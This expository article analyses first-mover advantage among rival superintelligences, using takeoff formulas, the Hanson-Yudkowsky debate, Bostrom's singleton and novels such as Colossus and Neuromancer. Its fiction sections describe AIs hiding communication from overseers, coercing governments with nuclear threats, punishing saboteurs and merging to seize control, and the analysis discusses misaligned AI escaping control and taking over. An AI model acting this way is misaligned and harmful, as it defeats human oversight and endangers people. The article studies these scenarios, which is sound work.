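# Multiple Superintelligences and First-Mover Advantage in Fiction and Takeoff Analysis

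## Background: what a lead is and when it matters

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If people build one, others may follow, and the first may or may not be able to stop them. Novelists and film-makers have explored this problem since the 1960s, and philosophers, economists and strategists have since studied it through arguments, formal models and scenarios. Much of their disagreement is about how large a lead the first system will have when the second arrives, and whether that lead will determine the outcome.

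### The terms

A superintelligence would outdo the best mathematicians, generals, engineers and salespeople all at once. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. Writers usually distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) puts AGI at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. It suggests that a superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice.

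Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this speed central to the question of who wins. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses an 18-month takeoff, which falls between fast and slow. He measures it from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

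A lead (or a lag, for the system that is behind) is the calendar time the second system needs to match what the first can do now. If a laboratory has a model in March that its nearest rival will match in June, the lead is three months.

First-mover advantage is any benefit of reaching a capability before rivals do, whether or not it settles the contest. For example, a laboratory that is ahead may win more customers and use the revenue to buy more chips. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic model of two states, separates the size of the capability gap from the size of the winner's advantage. This is sensible because a wide gap may be worth little if the leader cannot use it. For some parameter values in the model, both states race even though both accept that a mutual race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than the catastrophe.

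A decisive strategic advantage is an advantage, whether from moving first or from something else, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition. A country that could destroy every city on Earth, but would certainly be destroyed too, does not have a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, and that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

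Historical examples of a decisive lead are often disputed. When Katja Grace summarised Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her readers disagreed about two. One reader, Joshua Fox, pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men; others replied that smallpox and local rebels were responsible for much of that success. Fox also thought that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs. Another reader answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing vast territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so a few more ruined cities would not have crippled it. The same difficulty arises with AI, because whether an advantage is decisive depends on who the opponents are and how prepared they are.

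A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any challenge to itself. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine as examples. A singleton could contain many independent agents with clashing goals, as a liberal state does now. Bostrom allows that one could arise without conquest, through the spread of a moral code that everybody helps to enforce. A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity that its holder may leave unused, so having one does not by itself create a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the route to a singleton that most people fear or hope for, in which the holder of the advantage forcibly stops every other AI programme.

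An outcome is unipolar when one agent, called a singleton, holds the power that shapes the future, and multipolar when several do. Today's world of states is multipolar. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website, treats this arrangement as potentially unstable. Several powers may coexist indefinitely or collapse into one, whereas an established singleton would have the motive and the means to suppress any newcomer. A story that ends with several machines in balance may therefore end before the outcome is settled.

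### Company, state or machine

"The leader" may refer to a company, a state, or an AI system with its own goals, and these start from very different positions.

A company has researchers and chips but no army, and it operates on some government's territory. In a comment on Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano remarked that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. A company with a commanding lead over other companies may therefore gain no lasting power.

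A superpower already has an army and a large share of the world economy, so it needs less from its AI to gain a decisive advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* accordingly restates Bostrom's idea as the claim that some possible AI technology would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage. But a superpower also faces stronger rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the leading state might need a lead large enough to undermine its adversaries' nuclear deterrent, and that such a lead would be hard to establish while rivals can steal models or sabotage the work.

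An AI system with its own goals owns nothing at first. It runs on hardware that belongs to a company or state, and any lead it has comes from being that project's product. It may still be the most important contestant, since a country that beats its rival can still lose to its own AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) is chiefly about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Kokotajlo worried that a misaligned AI inside the leading project might take over the world, though he did not expect a human group to do so. Rendall and colleagues also distinguish between states and machines. A state that won a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch".

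Counting the AIs is also difficult. Grace observes that a company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's purposes. Together, the copies could then outperform the rest of humanity without anybody holding a decisive strategic advantage, because they would not act as a unit. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate so well that they can be treated as one. The two views are compatible. Which one applies depends on whether each copy pursues its customer's goals or goals it shares with every other copy, and few stories state this outright.

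### From months to a ratio

Laboratories and governments speak of leads in months. What a lead is worth depends on how much happens in those months.

Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months, and that the follower travels the same path as the leader, *L* months behind. The follower's capability today is what the leader's was *L* months ago. Since then the leader has gone through *L/d* doublings, so the ratio between the two is

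$$\frac{\text{leader's capability}}{\text{follower's capability}} = 2^{L/d}.$$

If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 2 to the power of one quarter, or about 1.2, times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 8 times as capable.

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
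| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

This is why the speed of takeoff matters so much to the number of winners. The lead in calendar time doesn't grow from one row of the table to the next, but more progress happens in each month.

The doubling time may change during the contest. The research group Forethought has modelled a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the improvement of AI software. Using assumed values for three parameters, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into a year or less, and about 40% that it would compress them into four months. If capability had been doubling yearly, three years' progress in four months would mean a doubling about every forty days. A three-month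 lead would then make the leader nearly 5 times as capable as the follower, up from 1.2 times before the explosion. Progress also accelerates in Gan's model, where the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only 3 to cover the second. A follower who stayed exactly three months behind would be at the halfway mark when the leader finished.

The formula assumes that the calendar lead stays fixed. The lead may shrink, for instance if the follower copies the leader's discoveries. It may also grow. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have modelled a "decisive economic advantage", in which AI capability, its deployment and the reinvested proceeds reinforce one another until the follower can no longer catch up.

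"Three months behind" can be ambiguous when the two parties progress at different rates. Gan separates the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and still remain ahead. In his calibration, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve. Ideas that spread from the leader account for 81% of the follower's initial progress, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. These figures are illustrative inputs and their consequences, not estimates of any country's position. They do show that the time a leader can pause without losing its lead may differ from the follower's calendar lag.

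Capability has no natural unit, so a system that is 8 times better by some measure of research speed need not be 8 times harder to defeat. A ratio of 1.2 could be enough where a narrow margin decides the outcome, as in finding a flaw in a rival's defences before the rival repairs it. The formula converts a lead into a capability gap, but whether that gap is enough to win depends on what the contestants can do to each other.

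### Four questions

Any account of rival superintelligences, fictional or formal, has to address how many systems arise, whether the first can stop the rest, what unequal rivals do, and what happens to humans. Many accounts address some of these questions only implicitly.

The number of systems depends on how many projects can afford to build one, how quickly they follow each other, and whether copies count as separate systems. To stop the others, the first system needs superior ability, but it also has to detect its rivals, reach them before they are ready, and be willing to act. For example, a system controlled by a cautious government might be able to stop its rivals but never do so.

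If the first superintelligence cannot or will not stop the others, they have to coexist on unequal terms. *Paths to singleton* asks why strong people and countries do not simply take everything from weak ones. It answers that conquest uses up a lot of resources, and that the most valuable thing the weak have is often themselves, and enslaving them destroys much of that value. These restraints may not apply to machines. A sufficiently superior AI might conquer using few resources, then copy itself onto the hardware it seized and use it as well as the former owner did. But a threatened AI could arrange for its hardware to become useless on capture, or could negotiate its surrender, so we cannot tell from inequality alone whether to expect war.

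The answers to the other questions don't determine what happens to humans. Bostrom holds that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and other coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. A bad one would bring down the whole civilisation, and no other power would be left to intervene or take in refugees. Several machines in balance would avoid that concentration of risk, but they might reach their balance by dividing among themselves everything that people need. People often make the mistake of assuming that a multipolar outcome is safe for humans.

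### What a story can show

Much of the thinking on these questions takes the form of fiction, which is peculiar evidence. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained that more than half the time he raised the subject of advanced AI, the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argued against starting from fiction. Filmmakers choose what happens in their films, and may choose war because peace is dull to watch, so ten films in which machines go to war do not count as ten observations of it happening.

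Each turn added to a plot makes the whole sequence less likely, even though it may make the story feel more real to the reader. If a plot has eight turns, each with an 80% chance of happening given those before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 17%.

Climate scientists use storylines to study sequences of events whose probability they do not know. *Storylines*, a paper on uncertainty in climate change, defines a storyline as a physically self-consistent unfolding of past events or of plausible future ones. Researchers assign it no prior probability and try to understand which factors drive it and how plausible those factors are. *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information* replaces the question of what will happen with the question of what difference a given intervention would make across a range of plausible futures. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues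 (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend a similar approach to AGI forecasts. They point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on the odds.

A good novel or scenario about superintelligence can show that a sequence of events is consistent, with no character forgetting what it knew a chapter earlier and no machine that is unbeatable on one page and helpless on the next. It can also show which assumption determines the ending, if the reader changes one and follows the consequences. But physics constrains a storm far more tightly than anything yet constrains an imaginary machine. For example, a story might have the first superintelligence disable all its rivals within a week of its creation. If the nearest rival is three months behind and capability doubles yearly, the first machine is only 1.2 times as capable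 as that rival. Either the author has assumed a much faster takeoff, or the rivals had left themselves undefended, or the ending does not follow. The story can't show how likely any of these conditions is. Neither can a formal model whose inputs were chosen for illustration, although the reader can at least change a number and run it again.

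## Rival machines in early fiction, 1965–1992

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, now called a superintelligence, as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

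Good's argument depends on the first ultraintelligent machine arriving far enough ahead that no one else's machine comes soon enough to matter. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, so the other machines in his account descend from the first, and his description of the intelligence explosion includes no second builder. But a rival laboratory a month behind would presumably continue its work and build a machine that did not descend from the first.

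The cost gave Good a reason to expect few builders. He thought a simulation of a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he doubted that anybody would provide more than a small fraction of that. He also guessed that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money. This makes a lead look fragile, since a government that has reached human level and fallen behind its rival need only double its budget. But the rival's machine would be improving itself while the government spent the money. Good gave no rate for the explosion, so we can't work out what a year's lead would be worth.

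Good had considered a second machine three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He wrote that there should sooner or later be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, however, he thought the machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government.

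Nothing in the essay really supports the "presumably". Good observed that machines can communicate much faster than a human committee, and that if they were connected tightly enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. This shows that a merger would be efficient, but not that two machines with opposed instructions would choose to merge. Four years later the British novelist D. F. Jones published a story with almost the same plot, in which both machines have nuclear missiles.

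### *Colossus*, step by step

In Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States of North America hands control of its nuclear arsenal to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. The government makes the transfer irreversible because it believes that an unemotional machine no one can interfere with will keep the peace better than politicians can. Charles Forbin, who led the project, has doubts, but the President is glad to be rid of the burden. Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) keeps the plot but changes some details.

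Almost at once, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine. In the film the message reads "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM", and it embarrasses the CIA, which had noticed a large Soviet defence project but not found out what it was. Forbin can only suggest that Colossus may be better than its builders thought. The Soviets then announce their machine, Guardian, so Colossus is first by very little.

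Colossus asks for a direct link to Guardian, and in the novel Guardian asks its makers for the same link. Both governments agree. Forbin thinks the request fits the machine's defensive mission, and the President in the film hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. At this stage people could still refuse without obvious harm.

The two supercomputers start by exchanging elementary arithmetic. In the film, the onlookers are amused to see them send each other the fact that two times one is two. The machines soon move on to mathematics that nobody present can follow, in a protocol that nobody can interpret. In Jones's novel, they exchange new scientific theories too quickly for either side to monitor. The American and Soviet leaders both fear that their secrets are leaking and agree to cut the link.

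Both machines demand that the link be restored, and the leaders refuse. Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, and Guardian fires one at Texas. Each machine is supposed to shoot down missiles heading for its own country, but in the novel each refuses to do so until the link is restored. Each threatens the people the other guards and withholds protection from its own, but neither attacks the other. Each government's only defence is therefore part of the threat. The leaders give in. In the novel the machines then destroy both missiles, although the explosions kill thousands. In the film Colossus stops the Soviet missile, but the American missile destroys an oil field and a nearby town in Siberia.

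The link between the machines is down when the missiles are launched, so either they had agreed on their response beforehand or each worked out what the other would do. Either way, they must have come to know each other very well in a short time.

From then on, Colossus and Guardian act as one. In the film, Colossus acquires a voice, announces that it has fused with Guardian, and orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. Guardian's creator is now redundant, and Soviet agents kill him on the machines' orders. Neither version dwells on what, if anything, Guardian conceded.

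People retain one form of leverage because the machines can't service the missiles themselves. Forbin's team plans to disarm the warheads during routine maintenance, which in the film means replacing the triggers with fakes over three years. Colossus notices, says nothing for a while, and then detonates warheads to teach the saboteurs a lesson. In the novel it also has a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles. When programmers in the film try to overload it with a doctored test program, it has them shot and names their replacements. Colossus needs human workers, but it watches them all and can replace any one of them.

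### What the merger depends on

Jones makes Colossus and Guardian nearly equal, which is surprising given how quickly they seem to advance from the multiplication table to unknown science. If they are growing at that speed, rather than revealing abilities they had from the start, a small lead should quickly become a large one. A machine that doubled its capability every day and had a week's start would be 128 times as capable as its rival. The most likely explanation for their equality is that the link between them closes the gap, because whichever machine is ahead teaches the other. A machine that expected a contest would keep its discoveries to itself, at least until it understood its rival.

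The machines also come to understand each other very easily. They begin with mathematics, which is sensible for strangers because both sides can check every statement. But Colossus couldn't learn from shared theorems what Guardian meant to do with its missiles, since a deceitful Guardian could prove the same theorems as an honest one. Colossus would need some other way to verify Guardian's intentions, such as inspecting its program. Neither Jones nor Good raises this problem.

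Colossus and Guardian do the same job for opposing countries. If their goals are to defend America and the Soviet Union respectively, those goals conflict whenever one country could gain by disarming the other. If both aim to prevent nuclear war, their goals do not conflict, and a single controller of every missile serves both. The film supports the second reading, since Colossus tells the world that it has prevented war as its designers intended. But both machines must have interpreted their goals this way independently. A Guardian that remained loyal to Moscow would have had good reason to feign friendship until it controlled the American arsenal.

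Later theorists would use the term "value merger" for a deal in which two AIs hand power to one successor with a weighted mix of their goals. The scenario *AI 2027* imagines such a deal between an American and a Chinese system. Colossus and Guardian have almost no differences in their goals to reconcile, so joining together mainly removes duplication.

Colossus shows the same confidence when it orders people to build a more advanced computer, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film. Good had noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Colossus may see the new computer as an extension of itself. If the new computer is a separate machine, Colossus is taking the same risk that it took with Guardian.

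### One mind absorbs, another resists

Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) also starts from Cold War computers. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an underground "Allied Mastercomputer", or AM, to run a world war that has become too complicated for generals. Readers usually take the American machine to have become conscious and then absorbed the other two, but a survivor recounts this so briefly that the order of events is uncertain. AM then kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

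AM has nobody to negotiate with. The other machines are powerful, but if they are not yet awake, they are closer to captured equipment than to rivals. Near-equality in hardware matters a great deal in *Colossus*, but it makes no difference once one machine has goals and the others do not. The humans still have some grim leverage, because AM can prolong their lives and prevent suicide but can't raise the dead. When two of the captives seize a chance to kill the other three, AM loses most of its victims and takes revenge on the narrator, the only one left.

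The plot of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is a burglary meant to merge two AIs. A rich family, the Tessier-Ashpools, owns both AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, and planned them as halves of a greater mind. Wintermute is programmed to seek the merger, so it doesn't have to discover that Neuromancer exists. The law forbids the merger, and an agency called the Turing Registry enforces the ban. Wintermute can't complete the merger alone because a person has to give a password at a terminal in the family's villa. It recruits a crew of criminals, including the hacker Case, and gives them a Chinese military virus to break through Neuromancer's defences.

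Wintermute and Neuromancer are hard to rank. Wintermute plans and manipulates, while Neuromancer can copy a personality and keep it running, and tries to hold Case in a simulated world with his murdered girlfriend. Neuromancer does not want to merge, so Gibson, unlike Jones, shows a merger that one machine has to force on the other. The humans have more leverage than in any of the other stories because one of them has to say the password, but they use it badly. Case works for whoever can remove the slow poison in his blood, and Wintermute kills the Turing agents who arrest him.

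The merged mind has removed its only rival on Earth, but it tells Case that it has already found a transmission from the Alpha Centauri system, which it believes came from another of its own kind. In the sequel, *Count Zero* (1986), the merged mind has broken up into several beings. A merger in Gibson's world may therefore reduce the number of machines only for a time.

### Factions and ranks

The AIs of Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) left human control centuries before the story begins. They form the TechnoCore, a society that advises the human government and supplies much of its technology. Which of them became superintelligent first does not matter to the plot. They know about one another because they share a society, and they have split into roughly balanced factions. The Stables want to go on living alongside people, the Volatiles want to be rid of them, and the Ultimates mainly want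 to build an Ultimate Intelligence, a godlike successor to which they would sacrifice the existing machines.

The Core is multipolar, but one faction is working openly to change that. Humans survive partly because the machines disagree, which is poor protection, since the factions may settle their differences at human expense. Humans have a stronger defence in Simmons's sequel, *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), because the Core turns out to live inside the network of portals that connects the human worlds, and to draw on the brains of the people who pass through it. The human leader has the network destroyed, which also breaks up her own civilisation. A later volume reveals that the machines survived.

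Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) has the widest inequalities in intelligence. Vinge divides the galaxy into zones that limit how intelligent anything can become. Superintelligence is physically impossible around Earth. Beings called Powers can exist only in the outermost region, the Transcend, and are so far above ordinary civilisations that those civilisations can barely talk to them. Human researchers at the edge of this region open an archive several billion years old and wake a malevolent Power, the Blight. The last stage of its growth is so quick that the researchers are still trying to get their ships away when it finishes.

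The Blight then enslaves whole civilisations and kills another Power, Old One, which had taken an interest in the threat. The two Powers don't bargain, and Old One has time to do little more than hide part of its knowledge in the mind of Pham Nuwen, a man it had assembled. One of the researchers' ships has escaped with the Countermeasure, a weapon from the same archive, and landed on a planet near the bottom of the region where advanced machines still work. The Blight can reach that far only through slower and stupider servants. Pham gets to the ship before them and sets off the weapon, which extends the slow zone outwards over the Blight.

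| Work | Which came first | How they learn of each other | How equal | What happens | What humans can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (novel 1966, film 1970) | Colossus, by very little | Colossus detects Guardian by itself | Nearly equal | They merge | Sabotage missiles during servicing, until Colossus punishes them |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | The American machine, on the usual reading | They run the same war | Similar hardware, but one wakes before the others | One absorbs the others | Kill one another to escape torture |
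| *Neuromancer* (1984) | Neither; one family planned both | Wintermute's programming directs it to its other half | Different strengths | They merge, although one resists | Give or withhold a password |
| *Hyperion* (1989) | No clear first | They belong to one society | Roughly balanced factions | They split over humans and over building a successor | Exploit the split; destroy the portals (in the sequel) |
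| *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | The Blight, though it lay dormant for billions of years | Old One hears reports of the Blight | Very unequal | The Blight kills Old One, and the Countermeasure destroys the Blight | Use a prepared weapon where the Blight is weak |

### If one machine were a year ahead

A year's lead would change *Colossus* more than any of the other stories. If capability doubled yearly, Colossus would be only twice as capable as Guardian when Guardian started up, and Guardian would not need to match it to launch a missile. The two might still merge, perhaps on terms that favoured Colossus. If capability doubled monthly, Colossus would be about 4,000 times as capable and could probably take anything Guardian had to offer.

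The more important change comes during the year itself, when Colossus has no Guardian to merge with. It might threaten Moscow to prevent its rival's completion, as it does in the film to have Guardian's creator killed. But Soviet officers would still control the Soviet missiles and could fire back. The machines' threats succeed in the story because a machine controls the weapons on each side. A solitary Colossus could bully its own government but would still face deterrence from abroad, unless it spent the year inventing a way around that. Jones's humans lose this protection because there are two machines, which counts against the hope that a second superintelligence would keep the first in check.

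In Ellison's story, an extra year's lead would change little, because one machine is already far enough ahead to absorb the rest. A less hateful machine than AM with the same lead would still rule, but it would treat people differently. In *Neuromancer*, extra capability would make Wintermute even better at manipulating people, but a human would still have to speak the password.

*Hyperion* is more sensitive to a head start, because its balance depends on no faction being able to act alone. With a year's lead, the Volatiles could exterminate humanity before the Stables could stop them, or the Ultimates could finish their god. In Simmons's sequel, however, far-future intelligences send agents back through time. If a machine can act on the years before its creation, it may not matter much which one people build first.

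Vinge's Powers show why a lead should be measured by capability rather than age. Old One has been awake for years when the Blight revives, but the Blight still kills it. Old One might never have matched the Blight however long it had lived, and in that case the gap between them can't be expressed in months. The Blight's superiority in the Transcend also doesn't carry over to the lower zones, where it has to rely on servants that a single ship can beat in a race. The Countermeasure works there because someone built it long before for use against this enemy. It also strands a large part of the galaxy's civilisations in the slow zone, where their ships and machines no longer work.

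## The case for a single winner and the first replies, 1993–2014

A year after *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge developed the idea behind its Powers in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such a mind could build a better one in less time, as Good had argued, so progress would accelerate beyond human control. Vinge called this event the Singularity because existing models of the future would fail at that point.

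Vinge's account allows for more than one such mind. He listed four routes to it (computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and improved human biology), so several might succeed at about the same time. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the dangerous version. This explains why one country might not stop alone, but Vinge said that progress would continue even if every government feared it. That claim assumes that governments acting together could not catch a cheat.

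Vinge also imagined a confined machine whose masters think a million times more slowly than it does. At that speed, the machine would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds, and a one-month lead would give it more than 80,000 years of thinking. But Vinge doubted that speed was enough, and asked whether a dog that lived for a thousand years would gain any human insight. He had also noticed that radical ideas, which once took decades to spread, now took about eighteen months. Leads get shorter when ideas spread faster. Vinge did not say whether faster thinking would help the leader more than faster copying would help its rivals. Fifteen years later, two other writers took opposite sides on almost exactly that question.

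### Yudkowsky's local takeoff

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on a blog about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky called this sudden growth "foom", and his case for it has five steps.

1. So far, whatever does the designing has stayed almost the same. Natural selection produced dinosaurs and cats but rarely improved its own workings, sexual reproduction being one of the few exceptions. People have built all of science with the same brain structures as the first farmers.
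2. An AI that understood its own code could redesign the part of itself that does the designing.
3. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next.
4. The process would therefore either stall or run away. Growth at a pace that people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely.
5. The AI would keep its gains. It might take over the poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them against later AIs, and it would have little reason to share discoveries with an AI that had different values.

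Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* explains the third step with the example of a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. If he reinvested the money at the same 5%, he would have about $115,000 after fifty years.

Compounding alone does not make a small lead unbridgeable, though. If two people save at 5% and one starts three months earlier, the first is always about 1.2% richer. For the gap to widen, the growth rate itself has to rise with capability. Let *C* be a system's capability and suppose that

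$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C^{k}.$$

When *k* is 1, this is ordinary compound growth. When *k* is below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. When *k* is above 1, growth speeds up. The table shows what the ratio of a leader's capability to its follower's would be if the leader started three months ahead and *r* were one twelfth per month.

| Months since the leader started | *k* = ½ | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
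|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 2 |
| 11 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 4 |
| 11.9 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 31 |

In the last column capability becomes infinite at month 12, so physical limits would have to intervene before then. Yudkowsky did not propose this equation, and he thought nobody could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively. But it shows that his conclusion depends on growth being faster than ordinary compounding, which lies exactly on the border between a lead that fades and a lead that explodes. Because steady compounding is only that borderline case, the equation gives some support to his view that a steady takeoff is unlikely.

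The equation also shows a gap in the argument, because growth that eventually runs away may take a long time to do so. If *r* were 1% a year, growth with *k* = 2 would take a century to explode, and rivals would have decades to copy the leader. Yudkowsky therefore needed other reasons to expect speed, and one was hardware. Our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, but a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as many computers in minutes. Another reason, given in Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, was that one improvement can set off a series of others, as he guessed had happened when human ancestors drew away from those of chimpanzees. This is only one example, and it took millions of years. It is also a weak guide to competition between laboratories, because a rival can learn from the leader's research papers and chimpanzees had no equivalent.

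### Hanson's replies

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

Hanson thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw very early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team with that aim for years. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

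Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". A mouse makes office work easier but hardly helps anyone invent a better mouse, so little of the gain went back into further improvement. That is a fair reply to the example, but it does not answer the point about the thousands of small insights, which an AI would also need. Yudkowsky's AI would have to produce them by itself, faster than the rest of the world combined.

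Hanson next replied that competitors learn from each other. He listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best firm in an industry outperforms the others, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. The gap grows when earlier wins help a firm win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when firms share standards, and when they buy parts from each other, since the winner's suppliers gain too. *Paths to singleton* applies similar reasoning to AI. If a project earns most by selling its algorithms or renting out its AI, any rival with money can use the best intelligence available to build its own, and several systems may stay roughly level. If a project's progress depends on things it cannot sell, it may do better to keep them to itself and extend its lead.

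Hanson also appealed to history. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, treats the arrival of farming and of industry as earlier singularities, each of which sharply raised the rate of economic growth. *How Many Singularities Have There Been?*, a 2008 blog post about the article, says that growth in each new era was between 60 and 250 times as fast as in the one before. If the world economy doubles about every fifteen years now, another jump of that size would make it double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought change could be this fast, but he expected many people to share in it, because the first farmers and industrialists had not left everyone else permanently behind. He admitted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but he attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily between people than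 between early organisms.

This history is less comforting than it sounds, because Hanson himself wrote that farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming. Farming had many winners, but most hunters were not among them. If AI systems displace people as farmers displaced hunters, information may leak freely among the AI systems without benefiting people.

### What they disagreed about

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their long debate suggests. Both thought that machine minds could bring a sudden acceleration. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list and added some of his own. The most important of these was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement.

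Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether an AI's work on its own design differs in kind from earlier innovation. Yudkowsky separated object-level improvements, such as a better engine, from meta-level improvements, which change whatever invents engines. Hanson replied that economists already study which innovations raise growth rates and which do not, and asked how Yudkowsky's distinction differed from theirs. Yudkowsky answered that grouping self-improving AI with farming and industry assumes the conclusion, since nobody had shown that all three have the same causes.

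They also disagreed about where the self-improvement would take place. An AI that draws most of its improvements from the world economy would speed up along with that economy, while one that can supply its own would speed up alone. Which of these happens depends partly on how AI works. Grace reports that Hanson framed the debate as whether any single change of architecture, or overall system design, could have a very large effect. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen an architectural change have such an effect compared with other reasonable choices. His experience ended in the 1990s and included no system that could do AI research, so it is weak evidence about one that can.

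Econlib (2013) published an economist's response that sided with Hanson, provided superintelligence is possible, and objected that observation teaches more about the world than imagination does. This matters for the speed of a takeoff because if an AI must wait for the results of experiments, thinking a million times faster will not make it improve a million times faster. Yudkowsky took up the returns on self-improvement again in a long 2013 report and called the subject an open problem.

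### Bostrom's singleton

While Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how one system might get ahead, Bostrom had been asking whether the world would come under a single agency by any route. Bostrom (1998) called such an agency a singleton, though he was still looking for a good definition of the term. His message contrasted a singleton with Hanson's model of a race to colonise space, in which rivals waste resources because they don't coordinate.

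In a 2006 paper, Bostrom stated the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this more likely true than not, and pointed to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton form, while cryptography might hinder one that relied on central control. He also thought a catastrophe could speed up its formation, as the two world wars had led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

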